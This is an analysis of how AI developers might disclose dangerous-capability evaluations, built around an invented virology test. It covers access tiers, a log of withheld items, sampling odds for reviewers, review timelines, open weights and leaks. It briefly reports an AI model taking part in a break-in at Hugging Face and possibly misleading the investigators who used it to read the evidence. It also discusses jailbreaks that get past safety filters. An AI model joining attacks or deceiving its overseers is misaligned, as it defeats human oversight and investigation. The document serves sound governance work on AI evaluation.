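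Because the proofs are machine-checked, readers don't have to trust Anthropic or its model about the mathematics. But a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem threatens the encryption that banks and governments plan to use, so people needed experts to judge that. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue switching to methods that resist quantum computers. On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST, said that it remained confident in its standards.

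The other findings concern cryptography that is already in use, and they remain unpublished. US officials responded to them that week by urging a faster switch to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The panel's assessment of the published papers doesn't cover these findings, so the public has very little evidence with which to check the officials' advice.

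People who discover an attack could use cryptographic tools to provide some evidence of it without revealing the method. If the attack already works in practice, an outsider could create a new key and ask the discoverers to break it. If it works only in theory or needs a computer that doesn't exist yet, the discoverers would need a zero-knowledge proof about the computing resources it requires, which is much harder to construct. In either case, they could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their findings so that experts could later check whether the warning matched what they knew at the time.

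A successful demonstration would also encourage attackers to search for the same method. The officials' caution is easier to accept here because organisations can act on a warning that doesn't describe the attack. To decide which systems to replace first, they need to know which kinds of cryptography are affected and roughly how soon.

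## A worked disclosure of one biology evaluation

This case is invented. A developer plans to release a model on March 1, 2027. It has tested the model on 120 private questions about practical virology, mostly about why an experiment failed and how to fix it. The model answered 58% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 31%. The developer wants to publish the result but withhold 12 elements of the evaluation. Withholding three of them is unjustified, though nobody outside the company knows that yet.

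### Who receives what

Before it runs the test, the developer decides what each kind of reader will get, so that no one can infer the result from how much it withholds. A government institute has chosen five vetted researchers and a separate review team of three.

| Part of the evaluation | Public | Vetted researchers | Outside reviewer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Outline of the attacker and the help that matters | Main steps, without methods | Everything | Everything, with severity and likely timing |
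| Questions and answers | Number, format and one redacted example | 20 questions each, with answers | All 120 | All 120, at the developer's office |
| Scores | Overall scores, margin of error and experts' result | Scores by topic | Every graded answer | Scores by topic |
| Transcripts | None | Redacted samples | All | The most hazardous, at the developer's office |
| Elicitation | Ordinary techniques, hours spent and active safeguards | General account of specialised techniques | Exact prompts and training data | General account of specialised techniques |
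| Safeguard tests | Number of testers, hours and success rate | Same as the public until repair | Everything | Everything, immediately |
| Reasons for withholding | The log | The log | Full reasons and the original text | Full reasons and the reviewer's findings |

The reviewer sees the most because it has to judge every claim. The government sees less because it mainly has to decide whether to act, and each extra copy of a transcript could leak. The public learns more about elicitation here than under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, but the Forum also favours publishing the human baseline, since doing so probably adds no risk.

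### The public entry and the log

The developer's public entry could read:

> We tested this model on 120 private questions about practical virology. Without its refusal training, it answered 58% correctly, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. Twenty virologists who could use the internet but not AI averaged 31% on questions in their own fields. Before the test, we told our outside reviewer that if the model scored above the experts' average, we could not rule out that it could give expert-level help to people with little laboratory training. We therefore treat the model as able to give such help and have added stronger filters. With refusal training and filters on, it scored 4%. The test does not show whether a novice could carry out the advice. Our staff wrote and ran the test, and two outside virologists graded the answers. We have withheld 12 items, which we list below.

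The developer tells the reviewer the threshold in advance, as in an example by McCaslin and colleagues where a company registers such a score with an outside body. The sample question should come with a note on how hard it is compared with the rest of the test, because the developer could otherwise choose an unusually easy one.

The log is harder to write, because readers need to know what is missing and an attacker may be one of them.

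| Item | What is missing | Ground | Reason | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wording of the questions | Hazard, test security | Could guide an attacker; later models could memorise them | March 2028 |
| 2 | Answer key and some grading rules | Hazard | Experts have confirmed the answers | March 2028 |
| 3 | Names and settings in the sample question | Hazard | Would identify a virus | March 2028 |
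| 4 | Transcripts | Hazard | Contain correct laboratory advice | March 2028 |
| 5 | Scores by topic | Hazard | Show where the model helps most | March 2028 |
| 6 | Full threat model | Hazard | Sets out the steps of an attack | March 2028 |
| 7 | Specialised prompts | Hazard | Could work on the released model | March 2028 |
| 8 | Data for extra training | Hazard, trade secret | Could improve other models; costly to collect | March 2028 |
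| 9 | Details of safeguard tests | Safeguards | Could help someone get past a filter | On repair, or June 2027 |
| 10 | Part of the elicitation method | Trade secret | Competitors could copy it | March 2028 |
| 11 | One paragraph of interpretation | Hazard | Discusses how useful some answers are | March 2028 |
| 12 | Part of the test's timetable | Trade secret | Shows how the company plans releases | March 2028 |

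The wording of item 9 would be the same if the testers had found no way past the filters. Attackers who read an entry such as "one working jailbreak" would know that there was something to look for.

Only items 10, 11 and 12 are withheld without justification, though they look as respectable as the others. Item 10 covers ordinary techniques, such as taking the best of five answers, which the developer has already described in a research paper. The paragraph in item 11 names no virus or method, and records that one of the two graders thought the model's best answers went beyond what most experts could offer, and that the company should have said so. Item 12 would reveal that staff had only three days to study the results. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to report all three kinds of information.

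### Checking the 12 claims

Suppose the reviewer has time to read only three items and picks them at random. There are 220 ways to choose 3 items from 12, and 84 of them include only justified claims. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance of missing all three unjustified claims is

C(9, 3) / C(12, 3) = 84 / 220 ≈ 38%

Reading more items helps, but finding every unjustified claim takes far more reading than finding one.

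| Items read | Chance of missing all three | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 9% | 9% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 38% |
| 12 | 0% | 100% |

Sampling works even worse against a developer that has made only one unjustified claim. A random sample of three would miss it 75% of the time, and a sample of six would miss it half the time.

The reviewer could instead start with the claims that look doubtful. In this log, five entries (items 8 to 12) have either a trade-secret claim or a vague description. They include all three unjustified claims, so a reviewer who reads any three of the five will find at least one. But a developer that expected this could describe item 11 as "assessment of specific laboratory advice" so that it no longer stood out. If only two of the unjustified claims were among the five suspect entries, a reviewer who read three of those entries would have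 a 10% chance of missing all the unjustified claims. With one, the chance would be 40%, slightly worse than choosing at random, and with none, the reviewer would always miss them.

Reading a mixture of suspect items and others is safer. If the reviewer reads two of the five suspects and one of the other ten items, picked at random, the chance of missing every unjustified claim is 7% if all of those claims are among the suspects and 70% if none are.

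With 12 items, though, the reviewer should read them all, which would also reduce the penalty needed to deter false claims. The reviewer may still fail to recognise a false claim. If it recognises each one 80% of the time, it will almost always find at least one of the three, but find all three only about half the time.

### A 90-day review when models ship every few weeks

TSCA gives EPA 90 days to decide on a claim. Release dates collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, show that a 90-day period would suit AI poorly.

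| Company | Releases, November 2025 to June 2026 | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 28, 56, 28, 49 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | 73, 12, 58, 42, 12 |

The average gap is about 40 days, so two newer models would typically appear during a 90-day review. Even the 30 days that Anthropic allows its outside reviewers is longer than four of the nine gaps. Across seven companies, flagship releases came 8 days apart on average in the first half of 2026, compared with 14 days in 2025, according to Segreto in *The Release Clock*, a personal newsletter. At the 2026 rate, a single body that took 90 days to review each of these models would have about eleven reviews open at once.

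Finishing the review before release would keep the developer from profiting from bad claims, but it would delay the release by three months. Since GPT-4, no model has led Epoch AI's index of AI capability for much longer than that.

The reviewer can save time by approving the test separately from the model. The questions, answer key, sample question and threat model stay the same until the developer changes the test, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved files would reveal any change. For the next model, the reviewer would mainly need to read the new transcripts, scores, safeguard tests and interpretation, which the developer could submit two weeks before release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly separates risk reports from model releases. The company publishes a full report every three to six months, and a shorter analysis when it releases a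 model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

### If anyone can download the model

If the model were released with open weights, the score of 4% with safeguards would mean little, because users could remove the filters and train away the refusals. The company could no longer hold back item 9 until it had made a repair, since it can't fix other people's copies. If the reviewer later concluded that the company had understated the danger, nobody could recall the model.

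The reviewer would therefore have to read all 12 items before the developer released the weights. The developer should also replace the 4% with a score obtained after specialists have spent a stated number of hours trying to remove the safeguards. It should publish the threshold result several weeks before release. This would be a sacrifice for a company in a fast-moving market. Epoch AI lists six open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek between January and June 2026.

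Those releases matter even to a developer that keeps its own weights private. On Epoch AI's index, Z.ai's downloadable GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June 2026, close to the 153.4 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months earlier. The index measures general ability, so the gap in virology could be longer or shorter. But a prompt that a filter blocks today might work on an unfiltered model within a year, and the developer should consider that before publishing the prompt.

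### A small developer

An outside review can cost a small company more than the test itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the break-in at Hugging Face, gives one of the few public figures. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI gave them free. For a company with $5 million in yearly revenue, that access would cost 8% of revenue, not counting the reviewers' pay.

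The virology disclosure takes much less work to review, because it has 12 items to read, compared with 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face case. If three specialists each spent three days on it at $2,000 a day, the review would cost $18,000. The specialists could also read the important passages themselves. The Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

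Illinois takes the simpler approach of exempting small companies. Its audit requirement covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Levi and colleagues add that a company that first qualifies after the requirement starts in 2028 has 90 days to retain an auditor, longer than any gap in the table of releases. But revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead proposes four levels of assurance and recommends the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI generally, which would let a small developer start with a lighter review.

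A small developer could also help the reviewer in cheaper ways. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested when one resource can replace another. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much access they had to a model's internals. More queries and computing power helped more than internal access when the task was to estimate a model's bias between two groups. Internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted the response to a different input.

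None of their tasks involved dangerous abilities, so the results may not carry over. They do suggest that the reviewer could check the 58% cheaply by running the 120 questions itself, but might need deeper access to confirm that the answers came from the right model. Skipping that access would save the small developer money but make the review less certain. The developer could save more by using a test that an outside group owns and runs, and it would then have no questions or answer key to protect.

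A shortage of qualified reviewers could still keep prices high. SB 813, which California's legislature passed in August 2026, would require the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028.

### A reviewer who disagrees

If the reviewer rejects the claims for items 10, 11 and 12 and the developer refuses to restore the passages, the contract might let the developer keep the dispute private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

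In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a description of the work's scope and terms. OpenAI limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private report contained more than 100. METR also wrote that it knew it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

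The published report opens with a sentence stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. The contract in the invented case could go further and guarantee the reviewer a short statement that the developer can't edit:

> We read all 12 withheld items and reject the claims for items 10, 11 and 12 because none of these items contains hazardous information or a trade secret. Item 11 affects how far readers should trust the company's conclusion.

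This attestation gives an attacker no useful information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar protections for evaluators who work inside a company. The developer would have only a narrow right to redact, and the evaluator would keep editorial control. Evaluators could take serious unresolved concerns to the board, and to a government body if the company still failed to act.

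The reviewer may be wrong, so the default should depend on the developer's reason for withholding an item. The developer could have two weeks to appeal over items 10 and 12, which it says contain trade secrets, and would otherwise have to publish them. Item 11 should stay secret until a government scientist has read it, because the developer says it is hazardous. Meanwhile, readers would know about a dispute they couldn't settle, and might reasonably trust the developer's conclusion less.

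### A leak from the restricted tier

Vetting protects against disloyal readers, but honest readers also make mistakes. In May, METR (2026) accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models but also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher reported the fault. In March, attackers had stolen a key, which they used for three weeks to consume about $600,000 in credits. METR was slow to notice because its ordinary work uses so much computing.

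If the virology questions leaked, the developer couldn't get them back, and later models might train on them. The developer can limit the damage by giving each of the five researchers a different 20 questions. A leak from one researcher would then expose only a sixth of the test, and the developer could tell whose copy it was. But no two researchers could compare their views on the same question.

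No researcher would have seen the remaining 20 questions. If a later model did much better on the leaked questions than on these 20, it had probably trained on the leaked ones. But with so few questions in each group, the gap would have to be about 30 percentage points to be convincing.

The reviewer should read the exact prompts and the most dangerous transcripts only at the developer's office, even though this makes the work slower.

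After a leak, the developer should immediately tell the government and warn other developers, who could adjust their filters to block requests based on the leaked text. What happens to the log depends on why the information was withheld. A trade secret claim should lapse once the secret is widely known, because little is left to protect. A leaked laboratory protocol should stay out of the public report, because the company's website reaches more people than an obscure forum, and publishing the protocol would confirm that the leaked version was genuine.
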